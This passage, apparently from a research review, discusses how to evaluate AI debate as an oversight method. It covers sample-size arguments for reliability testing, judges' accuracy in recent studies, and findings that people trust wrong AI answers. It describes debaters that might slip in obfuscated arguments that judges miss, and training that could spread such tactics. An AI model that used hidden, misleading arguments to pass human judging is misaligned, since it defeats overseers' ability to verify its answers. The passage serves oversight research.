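Most of these studies test whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. In her comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes argues instead for testing whether better-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer "with very high reliability". She objects to significance tests because detecting a small gain takes many debates, so each one has to be shallow and use few resources.

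Sample-size calculations support her claim. Researchers need about 1,560 debates in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement in judges' accuracy from 50% to 55%. They need only 29 debates to show that judges are right at least 90% of the time, if the judges get every one right, so they can spend hours on each. No group of human judges in the 2026 studies came near 90%. Carro and colleagues' best result was 65.3%, from people with no training in judging who read one short debate each.

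That doesn't necessarily rule out debate as a training method. Kenton and colleagues' judge made many mistakes but still provided a useful signal over thousands of problems. However, an average gain can hide a tactic that works only occasionally, and training would make such a tactic more common. A baseline can also be too easy to beat. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues want researchers to check that an oversight method does better than trusting the model.

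Irving thinks the later experiments were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He agrees with Barnes about the high standard, which he says set her trials apart from some of those experiments. But trained judges alone wouldn't solve the problem. If a debater made an obfuscated argument in one debate out of 50, a set of 29 debates would have only a 44% chance of including at least one, so the judges could get all 29 right without ever facing such an argument.

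Researchers therefore need to deliberately show judges such arguments. Irving, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, said in 2025 that he hoped to see more experiments with people and more datasets designed to probe obfuscation. Guan and Hou would wait until training is stable before testing hidden flaws, but a study of judges needn't wait. People wrote the obfuscated arguments in the original physics debates and could write new ones for trained judges to assess.
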